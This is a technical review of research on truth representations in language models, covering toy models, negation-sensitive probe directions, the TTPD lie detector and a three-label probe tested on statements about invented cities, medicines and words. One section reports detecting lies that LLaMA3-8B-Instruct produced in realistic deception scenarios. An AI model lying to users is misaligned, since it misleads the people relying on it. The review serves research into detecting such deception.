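1. Within 1,000 batches, the model memorised the facts. It gave the correct attribute a probability of nearly 1 in every sequence, including the false ones, where this was a mistake.
2. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, a linear truth encoding appeared quite suddenly. At about the same time, the model became less confident of the memorised attribute in false sequences.

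The order makes sense, because a model can't detect a mismatch with a fact it hasn't learned. At the end of training, a probe had an AUROC of 0.91 at the second subject but only 0.57 at the first attribute, where the mismatch first appears. The information is only useful for predicting the second attribute, and a one-layer model can compute it at the second subject, just before that prediction. In four of five runs with three layers, the model instead computed the truth value at the first attribute and then copied it forward.

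The separation appeared only after normalisation, as in the hand-analysed version. Small transformers trained on short English sentences went through the same two phases, with true sentences paired with true ones and false with false. But Ravfogel and colleagues trained each of these models on a single relation, such as where people work, and left transfer between relations to future work. This is a significant gap, because transfer between unrelated subjects is the main evidence for a single axis. The mechanism could explain such transfer, because a mismatch lengthens the activation whatever the statement is about. Statements about cities and statements about Spanish words could therefore end up on the same axis, though nobody has yet shown this in the toy setting.

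### Signs of the mechanism in larger models

The hypothesis predicts that false statements should make a model less confident of later facts, and they did in Llama-3-8B. When two false sentences came before a statement about someone's language, the probability of the correct answer was about 4.5 times lower than after true sentences. Adding the direction from false to true at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again. This fits the hypothesis, but a model that simply continues the pattern in its prompt would also repeat errors after seeing errors.

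A more direct test uses saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training. Ravfogel and colleagues gave each copy a series of statements and measured how often it completed the last fact correctly, how much more uncertain its predictions were after false statements than after true ones, and how well a probe could tell the two contexts apart.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra uncertainty after false statements (entropy) | Probe AUROC |
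|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see some resemblance to the two phases here, since the uncertainty gap keeps growing after memorisation slows down. But the probe's results show little delay. By step 20,000, memorisation and the probe's advantage over chance had both risen about three quarters of the way to their final values. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training.

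They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where it built up gradually over many layers. The broader idea that a model compares its own prediction with what the text contains could still be right, but Pythia probably doesn't use the specific mechanism that makes the toy model work.

### One axis with unequal ends

The toy model gives some support to both the one-axis and the separate-features views. Ordinary next-token prediction can produce activations that a single direction separates perfectly, without labels or a built-in notion of truth. A two-label probe on this model would find one axis with true at one end and false at the other.

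The two ends of the axis don't have the same status, though, because a false statement adds a mismatch signal to the activation and a true one adds none. If the signal is absent, the statement may be true, or the model may have failed to detect a mismatch. This differs both from a scale on which truth and falsehood are equal and opposite and from a pair of separate features, one for each.

Part of this asymmetry may come from the task. False attributes in the toy task are random, so the only useful response to a false context is to be less confident. Real falsehoods have patterns, so a model that recognises a conspiracy website can make specific predictions about what comes next, and might benefit from a dedicated feature for that kind of text.

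A pretrained model shows some evidence of a similar asymmetry. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced the score of a truth probe in Gemma-2-2B to the internal features that produced it. The most informative features detected falsehood, and the falsehood detectors were generally sharper than the truth detectors. One falsehood detector responded strongly to place names, which Palit and colleagues connect with mismatches such as "The Capital of France is Berlin". The best truth detector responded to factual claims in the style of a news agency.

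Their other results also fit the idea that the truth signal depends on the model's own predictions. Removing features that contributed to both the probe and next-token prediction cut the average truth score from about 42 to 3, while removing features that contributed only to the probe cut it to 30. These results come from one small model and one dataset. A feature that responds to place names in general isn't clearly a mismatch detector, since true statements about cities contain place names too. The toy mechanism also gives no reason to expect Gemma to have any truth detectors, even crude ones.

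### Invented cities and the word "not"

In the toy world, a statement is "true" if its attribute is the usual one for its subject in the training data, so a widespread misconception would count as true. Every subject also has a memorised attribute, so every statement the model is given is either true or false.

The equations do imply what would happen if it met one. Training starts with W at zero and never changes the part of W that belongs to a token the model hasn't seen, so an unfamiliar name contributes nothing to the comparison. With all coefficients at 1, the scores on p would be:

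| Pair | Squared length of the remainder | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Riga, Latvia | 0 | 0.71 |
| Riga, Kenya | 4 | 0.58 |
| Staakess (invented), Latvia | 2 | 0.63 |
| Staakess, Marbate (both invented) | 0 | 0.71 |

A statement that places an invented city in an invented place would get exactly the same score as a true statement, so a single axis needn't put statements that are neither true nor false in the middle. A model that only detects mismatches needs something else to distinguish a lack of conflict from a lack of information. Ravfogel and colleagues didn't test such statements, and a larger model may well have some other way to register that a name is unfamiliar.

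A mismatch detector that ignored the word "not" would give reversed outputs for negated statements, as the polarity-sensitive direction t_P does. It would act like the association signal that Marks and Tegmark suspect in early layers.

In real models, t_P is strongest in the early layers. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in activations each direction explains. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% and the general truth direction t_G for about 10%, but t_G had overtaken t_P by the middle layers. This may be because early layers check whether the subject and attribute match, and later layers combine the result with any "not" in the sentence. The toy model has no token for "not", so it can't show how a network would learn that second step.

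## The view that a second direction tracks negation

Truth probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on statements containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, took this as a sign that such probes had not found truth. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler argue instead that the model does have a general truth direction, t_G, but that a probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes it with a second direction, t_P, which reverses under negation.

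### Below chance on negated facts

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a probe designed by Azaria and Mitchell and applied it to LLaMA 30b, an older Meta model with 60 layers. The probe is a small neural network rather than a linear classifier. They trained it on affirmative statements about subjects such as animals, capitals and inventions, and it did fairly well on a subject it had not seen, either scientific facts or companies. They then tested it on negated versions of some of the test statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

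They also tried to fix this by training new probes on all the affirmative statements, including those from the test subject, and on negated statements from the other subject.

| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Negated facts | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Negated facts, after the repair | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Negated companies | 43% | 46% | 56% |
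| Negated companies, after the repair | 60% | 63% | 57% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50%. Before the repair, five of the six scores on negated statements were below 50%, and the repair raised them only slightly above it.

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some feature that coincides with truth in the training data. One of their candidates, "true and contains no negation", doesn't quite fit the results, because a probe for that property would label every negated statement false and be right about half the time. To score 37%, a probe has to accept false negated statements more often than true ones, so something in the activations was tracking truth with the sign reversed.

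### One signal that flips and one that doesn't

Bürger and colleagues describe activations with a short formula. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Let μ be the average activation for statements of the same topic and polarity. Then, approximately,

activation = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

The t_G term depends only on whether the statement is true. The t_P term depends on the product τp, which is 1 for "Riga is in Latvia" (true and affirmative) and also 1 for "Riga is not in Latvia" (false and negated). In effect, t_P depends on whether the statement would be true with any "not" removed.

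Putting in the signs, truth lies along t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and along t_G − t_P for negated ones. Suppose activations have two numbers, with t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1.5). A probe trained on affirmative statements then finds the direction (1, 1.5). If t_P shrinks to (0, 0.5), the probe finds (1, 0.5) instead. The scores, with μ removed, are:

| Statement | Activation, long t_P | Score | Activation, short t_P | Score |
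|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia (true) | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 |
| Riga is in Estonia (false) | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 | (−1, −0.5) | −1.25 |
| Riga is not in Estonia (true) | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 | (1, −0.5) | 0.75 |
| Riga is not in Latvia (false) | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.75 |

With the long t_P, the probe gets every affirmative statement right and every negated statement wrong. With the short one it gets everything right, although it still points partly along t_P. In general, the probe's score for a true negated statement is

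(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

so all that matters is which of the two directions is longer. If they are equally long, the probe can only guess on negated statements. This holds whatever the angle between t_G and t_P.

The formula may also explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's repair, adding 550 negated statements to about 16,000 affirmative ones, did so little. If a share q of the training statements is negated, a difference-of-averages probe finds a direction proportional to t_G + (1 − 2q) t_P. Negated statements made up roughly 3% of their total, and at that share the direction hardly differs from the one for affirmative statements alone. In the example with the long t_P, about 28% of the training statements would have to be negated before the probe stopped inverting negations. The calculation is only a rough guide to Levinstein and Herrmann's case because their probes were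 neural networks, which can give rare examples more influence than an average does.

### Estimating the two directions

The easiest way to find t_G and t_P is with averages. Vicidomini writes each fact in four forms, true and false, affirmative and negated, and takes two differences:

t_A = (average of true affirmative) − (average of false affirmative)

t_N = (average of true negated) − (average of false negated)

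According to the formula, t_A = 2(t_G + t_P) and t_N = 2(t_G − t_P). Adding these equations gives a multiple of t_G, and subtracting them gives a multiple of t_P. Bürger and colleagues instead fit the formula by least squares, choosing the t_G and t_P that make its errors as small as possible. With equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, the two methods give the same directions.

Bürger and colleagues then built a lie detector called TTPD, short for "training of truth and polarity direction". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad set out a version of it step by step:

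1. Subtract the average activation from every activation.
2. Find a truth direction by least squares.
3. Train a logistic regression to tell affirmative statements from negated ones, which gives a polarity direction.
4. Compute each activation's score on both directions.
5. Train a final logistic regression to predict truth from the two scores.

The polarity direction in step 3 separates sentences with a "not" from sentences without one, whether they are true or false, so it is different from t_P. One reason to include it is that the averages μ can differ between the two kinds of sentence. Suppose true and false affirmative statements score 1 and −1 on the truth direction, but negated statements all score 3 higher, at 4 and 2. No single cut-off separates true from false, but a classifier that also has a polarity score can subtract 3 from the negated statements' scores.

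Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's version differs from Bürger and colleagues' formula only in its least-squares step, which predicts the labels from the activations rather than the activations from the labels. This change can tilt the direction, as logistic regression does.

### How well the detector works

Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional pattern in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, so they call it universal. Their classifier, TTPD, classified simple statements with 94% accuracy.

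Bürger and colleagues also tested TTPD on lies that the model itself produced, using 52 realistic scenarios written by Pacchiardi and colleagues. In each scenario, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct reads some background and then makes a statement that may be false. Bürger and colleagues report that TTPD scored 95 ± 2%, against 79 ± 8% for logistic regression. Contrast-consistent search, which uses no truth labels and looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite answers, scored 73 ± 12%. The published abstract gives 94% for TTPD on these lies, but another abstract on the conference's website gives 82%, so the result probably depends a good deal on details of the method or the test.

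These accuracies mainly support t_G. A direction fitted to short sentences about cities and animals still worked on a model's own lies in much longer texts, so it can't depend only on the wording of the training sentences. The accuracies are weaker evidence for t_P, which is supported mainly by the fact that probes fail when only the polarity changes.

*Social Priors* (2026) later applied the method to a larger model, fitting t_G at layer 49 of Qwen3-32B. This direction separated true from false perfectly among affirmative statements and among negated ones. Without refitting, it had an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00 on 200 new statements in each of the study's 15 models, so fine-tuning had not damaged it much.

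### A balance that shifts with depth

Bürger and colleagues studied one layer of each model. Poulis and colleagues tested every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the relative importance of t_P and t_G changes across layers.

| Layer | Share of truth-related variation along t_P | Along t_G | Affirmative probe on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 38% | about 10% | almost completely inverted |
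| 12 | about 33% | about 33% | between the two |
| 16 | smaller, and falling | larger than t_P's | works well |

The inversion lasts from layer 4 to layer 10, which the formula predicts fairly closely. If each share grows with the square of the direction's length, t_P is nearly twice as long as t_G at layer 7, so a probe trained on affirmative statements should swap true and false on negated ones. At layer 12 the lengths are equal and the probe should transfer poorly, and in later layers it should transfer successfully. The equal lengths may also explain the mixed result that *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reported for this family of models near layer 12.

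Bürger and colleagues had analyzed layer 12 in a closely related model. Poulis and colleagues therefore conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a "stage of transition" rather than a universal property of truth directions. Bürger and colleagues use "universal" differently, to mean that the pattern appears in many models, which can be true even if it appears at only some layers of each. But if t_P fades in later layers, a single axis describes those layers well enough, and the second direction is part of how the model arrives at that axis.

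This order fits the idea that early layers compute whether Riga is in Latvia and later layers apply the "not". If so, t_P represents the result of the first step and t_G that of the second.

The two directions account for only about half of the truth-related variation at layer 7 and about two thirds at layer 12. Some of the rest may be topic-specific truth signals.

Levinstein and Herrmann's results are harder to reconcile with this account, because their probes failed in layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model. If t_P were always temporary, it should have faded by then. Their probes were nonlinear and read the last word rather than the full stop, although Levinstein and Herrmann found that the choice of token made little difference. LLaMA 30b is an early model and may never have developed a t_G stronger than t_P.

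*Probing the Geometry of Truth* gives that last explanation some support, because its probes transferred from affirmative to negated statements more reliably in more capable models. In the formula, t_G would outweigh t_P in those models.

A model can also give wrong answers about negated statements even when its activations encode whether those statements are true. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions, which developers have trained further to act as assistants. Probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models still answered incorrectly about negated statements, and post-training corrected those answers.

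Laubrock exchanged activations between versions of four models to find where the repair took place. From the middle layers on, it was in the tokens after the statement, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer. In earlier layers, the activations of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models. Post-training therefore mainly changed how the models turned their representations into answers, so better answers about negated statements aren't good evidence that t_G has overtaken t_P. The question can also affect probes, since Poulis and colleagues found that asking a model to judge correctness changes its truth directions.

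### A small model, halfway through

Vicidomini provides the clearest numbers for the inverted stage, measured at layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts held out from training.

- A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones.
- The general direction t_G had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements.
- The cosine similarity between t_A and t_N was −0.415.

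A negative cosine means that t_P is longer than t_G. If the two are perpendicular, a cosine of −0.415 means that t_P is about 1.56 times as long as t_G, almost the same ratio as in the example with the long t_P. Llama-3.1-8B had already passed this stage by its halfway point, which fits the idea that weaker models make the change later or less completely.

Vicidomini also recovered t_P without using labels for which statements were negated. The procedure takes pairs of statements that differ in truth, subtracts one activation from the other, and finds the direction along which these differences are largest overall. When the pairs were a mixture of affirmative and negated ones, that direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. This is because the differences are 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative pairs and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones, so if t_G and t_P are perpendicular,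 the procedure finds whichever is longer. The same procedure at a later layer of a stronger model should find t_G.

At layer 16, Vicidomini compared a single direction with a logistic regression that could use the whole activation. One direction was nearly enough for affirmative statements alone when the facts were familiar and of similar kinds.

| Statements | AUROC, one axis | AUROC, full probe | Gap |
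|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, many of them obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs, CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Vicidomini reads the first two rows as evidence that truth spreads over more directions when a model doesn't know the facts. A difference of 0.011 between the gaps is weak evidence, particularly with only 45 pairs in the first row, though Vicidomini reports the same trend when comparing models within a family. The third row is more striking because a single direction, which has to work for every kind of statement, does much worse on mixed material than a probe that can combine several directions.

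Polarity shouldn't explain that gap, since Vicidomini designed the pairs to be affirmative. But many correct answers in TruthfulQA deny a popular myth, so some pairs may contain negation. If none do, adding t_P to t_G would not close the gap, and the model must have other truth-related directions that vary with the material.

### What the decomposition takes for granted

For a single topic, Bürger and colleagues' decomposition is always possible, because one can define t_G and t_P from the sum and difference of any two directions t_A and t_N. For example, a model might have two unrelated truth directions, (1, 0) for affirmative statements and (0, 1) for negated ones. Their sum, (1, 1), would classify both kinds correctly and look like a general truth direction, though nothing in the model would correspond to it.

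The AUROC of 0.954 for t_G on negated statements is weaker evidence than it seems, because Vicidomini used negated statements to fit t_G, and because the sum of two equally long directions classifies both affirmative and negated statements unless the directions are exact opposites.

If the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements were unrelated, a probe trained on affirmative statements would score every negated statement at 0 and do no better than chance. An AUROC of 0.079 is far below chance, so at that layer the two directions must share a component whose sign flips under negation. In later layers of stronger models, the same kind of probe succeeds on negated statements, so there the directions must share a component whose sign doesn't flip. The evidence for t_P therefore comes mainly from inversions in early layers and weak models, and the evidence for t_G from transfer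 in later layers.

### Two dimensions but still one opposition

Bürger and colleagues' formula describes a two-dimensional truth space with a single truth value, τ, rather than separate features for truth and falsehood. Changing a statement from true to false reverses both terms. Affirmative statements lie on one line through their average, with true at one end and false at the other. Negated statements lie on a second line, and the true ends of both lines are on the same side along t_G.

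If truth and falsehood were separate features, a statement could have both or neither. Bürger and colleagues' formula cannot distinguish these two cases, because the only natural value of τ for either is 0, which would place both statements at the average μ.

This isn't evidence against separate features, because the formula assumes that truth and falsehood are opposites, and data labeled only true or false can't test that assumption. The second dimension appears because the researchers added a label for polarity, and it can only reflect the difference between affirmative and negated statements.

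### Whether t_G is a feature of its own

A commenter on Bürger's LessWrong summary of the paper asked whether t_G is an elementary feature that the model uses or a combination of several others. The commenter's examples included a feature for being true at the end of a sentence, and one that flips depending on whether the text is in French.

Suppose the model has a language-independent truth direction, g, and another direction, f, that separates true from false one way in English and the opposite way in French. Training on both affirmative and negated English statements would cancel t_P but not f, so the researchers would find g + f and call it t_G. If f were longer than g, their detector would label true French statements false and false ones true, just as probes trained only on affirmative statements do with negated ones.

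In their reply, Bürger and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, because nobody can test every possible change in the data. They learned t_G from simple sentences on a few topics, all ending in a full stop, but they point out that it also worked on new topics, new types of statement, realistic lies and sentences with other endings, such as an exclamation mark. They agree that many more tests are needed, and doubt whether elementary features exist at all.

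These tests make it unlikely that t_G depends heavily on topic or punctuation. They provide less evidence about whether the model uses t_G, which steering experiments can test. They also don't show that t_G is the more basic of the two directions. If early layers check the claim inside a sentence and later layers apply the "not", the model computes t_P first, then combines it with the sentence's polarity to get t_G.

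That would also make polarity harder to define than it looks in the formula. "Riga is outside Latvia" contains no "not", yet a model might process it as the denial that Riga is in Latvia. Bürger and colleagues list this among their open problems and say a better detector would have to estimate from the activations whether the model treats a statement as affirmative, negated or neither.

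## The view that true, false and neither have separate directions

The directions t_G and t_P come from statements labeled true or false, so they can't show how a model represents a statement it has no basis for judging. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add a third label for such statements. In a paper first released in 2025 and accepted for the language-processing conference EMNLP 2026, they argue that true, false and neither each have their own direction, and that the true and false directions are not opposites.

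### Three assumptions they reject

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to three assumptions in earlier work on truth probes.

1. Truth and falsehood share one axis. They write this as P(φ) = 1 − P(¬φ), where φ is a statement, ¬φ is its negation and P is the support that a model's stored knowledge gives to each.
2. The labels in an atlas or dictionary match what the model has learned. They add that a probe's score is not a degree of belief. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain, or just that the probe works badly.
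3. The final token carries the truth value. When they applied a difference-of-averages probe to every token in Llama-3-8B, it gave confident verdicts on words such as "city" and "of", before the sentence had claimed anything. In one example, it correctly indicated "false" at a full stop and then switched to "true", with a score of 0.95, at a question mark later in the text.

Their formula for the first assumption actually expresses negation consistency, which can fail even if a model has a single truth axis. Evidence against negation consistency therefore isn't automatically evidence against a single truth axis, or vice versa.

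### Support for a statement and for its negation

Their definitions use two thresholds, ζ and ξ, each above 0 and at most 1:

- true: P(φ) ≥ ζ
- false: P(¬φ) ≥ ξ
- neither: P(φ) < ζ and P(¬φ) < ξ

A single scale with a wide middle band satisfies the definitions of true, false and neither, although proponents of separate directions present the third case as something that one axis can't accommodate. If the probabilities of a statement and its negation always sum to one, the statement counts as neither when P(φ) lies between 1 − ξ and ζ, where ζ is the threshold for true and ξ the threshold for false. This range exists whenever ζ + ξ is more than 1. For example, if both thresholds are 0.8 and the model gives a statement and its negation 0.5 each, the verdict is "neither".

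If the thresholds are low, a statement could count as both true and false, which four-valued logics treat as a separate truth value. The definitions also don't distinguish balanced evidence from no evidence. "The next toss of this fair coin will be heads" and "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" could both count as neither, though a model has learned a good deal about coins and nothing about Staakess.

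The experiments do not use the thresholds. Their "true" and "false" labels come from databases, and "neither" means that the names in the statement are invented.

### Invented cities, medicines and words

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built three datasets of short statements, about half of them negated.

| Dataset | Statements | Share labeled neither | Example of a neither statement |
|---|---|---|---|
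| City locations | 7,252 | 24% | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Medical indications | 6,903 | 14% | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Word definitions | 8,500 | 41% | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

To invent names, they broke real ones into overlapping pieces of two or three letters, counted how often each piece follows another, and generated new names with the same statistics. They then removed names that already existed. Of 500 candidate city names, 310 were absent from a geographical database, and 219 of those remained after a web search for cities with the same or nearly the same name. They randomly paired the invented cities with invented countries.

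The experiments covered 16 open models with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Seven were base models and nine were chat models, including two versions of Llama trained further on medical text. Each statement was kept in the same data split as its negation, so no probe was trained on one and tested on the other.

### A probe that searches every token

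Their probe, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), treats a statement as a bag of activations, one per token, on the assumption that only a few carry the truth signal. Training a detector for "true" takes three steps.

1. Fit a support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two groups. Every token in a false or neither statement has to score low, but a true statement needs only a few high-scoring tokens. The method therefore sets a lenient target for its average score, (2 − n)/n for n tokens. With ten tokens the target is −0.8, which is the average of one token at 1 and nine at −1.
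2. Relabel the tokens in the true statements. A token counts as positive only if it scores near the top and belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". All the others become negative.
3. Fit an ordinary support vector machine to the relabeled tokens.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train an is-false detector and an is-neither detector in the same way, each to separate one kind of statement from the other two. A further regression turns the three detectors' scores into probabilities.

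The last step, conformal prediction, decides when the probe should abstain. It compares each possible label with a set of labeled statements that the researchers held back for calibration. For example, suppose the probe gives 0.7 to true, 0.2 to false and 0.1 to neither. The method measures how badly a label fits as

(1 − (p(label) − highest other p)) / 2

which is 0.25 for true, 0.75 for false and 0.8 for neither. If 30% of the calibration statements fit their correct labels at least as badly as 0.25, but only 4% as badly as 0.75, the method keeps "true" and rejects the other two, because its cut-off is 10%. If it keeps no labels or more than one, the probe abstains. When the test statements resemble the calibration statements, the set of kept labels contains the correct one at least 90% of the time on average.

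Two-label probes got the same treatment. They had never seen a neither statement, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad counted an abstention as the answer "neither".

### What the third label does for the scores

They measure performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance. If c is the share of correct answers, p_k the share of statements that the probe gives label k, and t_k the share that really have it, the coefficient is

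(c − Σ p_k t_k) / √((1 − Σ p_k²)(1 − Σ t_k²))

The table shows averages over the models, using each model's best layer and test statements from the same dataset as the training statements. The two-label results and the ordinary support vector machine results use only the final token.

| Probe | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, two labels | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
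| TTPD, two labels | 0.67 | about 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary support vector machine, three labels | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| sAwMIL, all statements | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| sAwMIL, without its abstentions | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The gap between the two-label and three-label probes mostly reflects how the test treats statements that are neither true nor false. A probe that sorted every statement about a real city correctly, and called half of the statements about invented cities true and half false, would score 0.66 on the city dataset. The difference-of-averages probe scored 0.68, and it was quite good at telling true statements about real cities from false ones.

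The third label also seems to matter more than the search through the tokens. When both had to classify everything, an ordinary support vector machine at the final token did slightly better than sAwMIL. For these simple statements, the final token therefore holds about as much usable information as the whole sentence. sAwMIL does better when the probe's input doesn't mark where the claim ends. With every token as input, it beat the ordinary support vector machine in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, although the ordinary one was trained only on final tokens.

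sAwMIL recognised between 94% and 100% of the neither statements, depending on the model and dataset. The models' own answers were less reliable. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to choose between the options, it called 65% of the invented-city statements false and only 27% neither. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, which had the best overall score on the city dataset, answered "neither" for 71%. Gemma-2-9B did so for 93%, but it also gave that answer for about 40% of the statements about real cities. So the activations clearly distinguish these statements from the others, even in models that don't express the difference when asked.

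### Where two-label probes put invented cities

Conformal prediction makes a two-label probe abstain only near the middle of its scale. This makes it a fair test of the simplest single-axis prediction, that statements the model knows nothing about should score somewhere between true and false. Here is how the difference-of-averages probe classified statements about invented cities in four models:

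| Model | Labeled true | Labeled false | Labeled neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 4% | 79% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7% | 66% | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat version | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66% | 17% | 17% |

Most of these statements fell far from the middle, but not consistently on one side. The base and chat versions of Gemma-2-9B gave nearly opposite results, even though the probes read the same layer. The contrast was larger with TTPD, which labeled nearly all of the invented-city statements false in the base model and 98% of them true in the chat model.

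Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that two-label probes rely on spurious cues. That's plausible, but the model could still have a single truth axis. Imagine activations with two numbers, where the first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second measures how unfamiliar the names are. The second is close to 0 for real cities and 6 for invented ones. The version of the difference-of-averages probe in this experiment divides each difference by how much the activations vary, as in Marks and Tegmark's corrected formula. Suppose the variance is 1 for the first number and only 0.02 for the second, because all the training cities are real. If the true and false averages happen to differ by 0.01 on the second number, the probe direction is

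(2/1, 0.01/0.02) = (2, 0.5)

An invented-city statement at (0, 6) then scores 3, higher than the 2 of a typical true statement. If the accidental difference had been −0.01, the statement would have scored −3, lower than a typical false one. Tiny accidental differences in the training data could therefore put the same kind of statement at opposite ends of the scale in different models.

When someone uses a two-label probe as a lie detector, its confident classifications of unfamiliar material may be meaningless. This problem comes from the probe's training data, though, and would arise however the model represents truth.

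### How well the three-label probe transfers

If the three directions are general, a probe trained on cities should also work on medicines and words. The table gives sAwMIL's average scores over all test statements. The last row is a baseline, calculated from the make-up of each dataset, for an imaginary probe that recognises every statement with invented names and guesses between true and false for the rest.

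| Training data | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Baseline | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The probe transfers well from words to cities, scoring 0.90 against a baseline of 0.42, but much less well from cities to words, where it scores 0.63. If it recognised all the invented words, that score would mean it was right about only 59% of the real ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest that the city dataset is too specialised, while the word dataset covers a wide range of subjects. This fits Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that adding more kinds of training data helps more than adding more examples of the same kind.

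They also report higher transfer scores for sAwMIL, between 0.82 and 0.88, but those exclude the statements on which it abstained. When those statements are included, its averages for the three training sets are 0.63, 0.76 and 0.81. The ordinary three-label support vector machine, reading the final token, scored 0.61, 0.74 and 0.77. Two-label probes again did worse, partly because they had no good way to label a statement "neither". The difference of averages scored 0.21 to 0.43, and TTPD scored 0.36 to 0.62.

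### Directions that are not opposites

The angle between the is-true and is-false directions is the evidence most directly relevant to the shape of the encoding. Their cosine similarity would be −1 on a perfect single axis with no third group. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found the directions less opposed than that for both kinds of three-label probe, and less opposed for sAwMIL than for the ordinary support vector machine. They infer that models encode true and false as "related rather than polar concepts".

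They also calculate the effective rank of each pair, which measures how many dimensions the two directions effectively span. It is 1 if both lie on one line and 2 if they are perpendicular and equally long. The averages were 1.73 for the support vector machine and 1.93 for sAwMIL. Under the usual definition, based on the entropy of the singular values, two equally long directions with these effective ranks would have cosine similarities of roughly −0.82 and −0.50.

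The reported ordinary rank of 2 adds little evidence. Any two directions that are not exactly parallel have rank 2, and small random errors in fitting them are enough to keep them from being exactly parallel.

### How one axis can give the same angles

A simple illustration shows why these angles don't establish separate directions for truth and falsehood. Let the class averages be

- true: (1, 0)
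- false: (−1, 0)
- neither: (0, h)

True and false are exact opposites on a single axis here, and h is the distance of the neither statements from that axis. Now compute each direction as one class average minus the mean of the other two:

is-true = (1, 0) − (−0.5, h/2) = (1.5, −h/2)

is-false = (−1, 0) − (0.5, h/2) = (−1.5, −h/2)

Their cosine similarity is

(h²/4 − 2.25) / (h²/4 + 2.25)

The true and false directions both point away from the statements that are neither, and this shared component makes them look less opposed. A support vector machine behaves differently because it maximizes the gap between classes rather than comparing their averages. The next table gives the results of both methods when each class is reduced to a single point at its average.

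| h | Cosine, difference of averages | Cosine, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.38 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.80 |

The model has one truth axis in every row, but either method can produce perpendicular directions. The angle depends on how far away the third group is and on how the researcher fits the probe. The earlier toy model, which had separate features for truth and falsehood, also produced −0.80, the value here at h = 1, so both arrangements can produce the same angle.

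The design of sAwMIL may push its directions further from opposition. When it learns to detect true statements, the tokens before the claim is complete serve as negative examples. They do the same when it learns to detect false statements. Both detectors therefore benefit from a signal that the claim is complete, whatever its truth value. Suppose the directions are (1, s) and (−1, s), where s is the strength of this shared signal. Their cosine similarity is

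(s² − 1) / (s² + 1)

which is −0.5 when s is about 0.58. The ordinary support vector machine saw only final tokens, so it had no reason to learn such a signal. This could explain why its directions were more opposed. It would also mean that sAwMIL's less negative cosine says something about the method rather than about truth in the model.

One would expect these angles whether or not truth and falsehood were separate features, so none of this shows that the models have a single axis.

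### Lack of knowledge or unfamiliar names

The is-neither direction has a different problem, which is that every neither statement contains two invented names and no true or false statement contains any. A detector for strange names would therefore identify neither statements very well in all three datasets and would transfer between them. The contrast between invented and real names is especially sharp for medicines, because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad removed real medicines and diseases whose names never appear in common collections of text.

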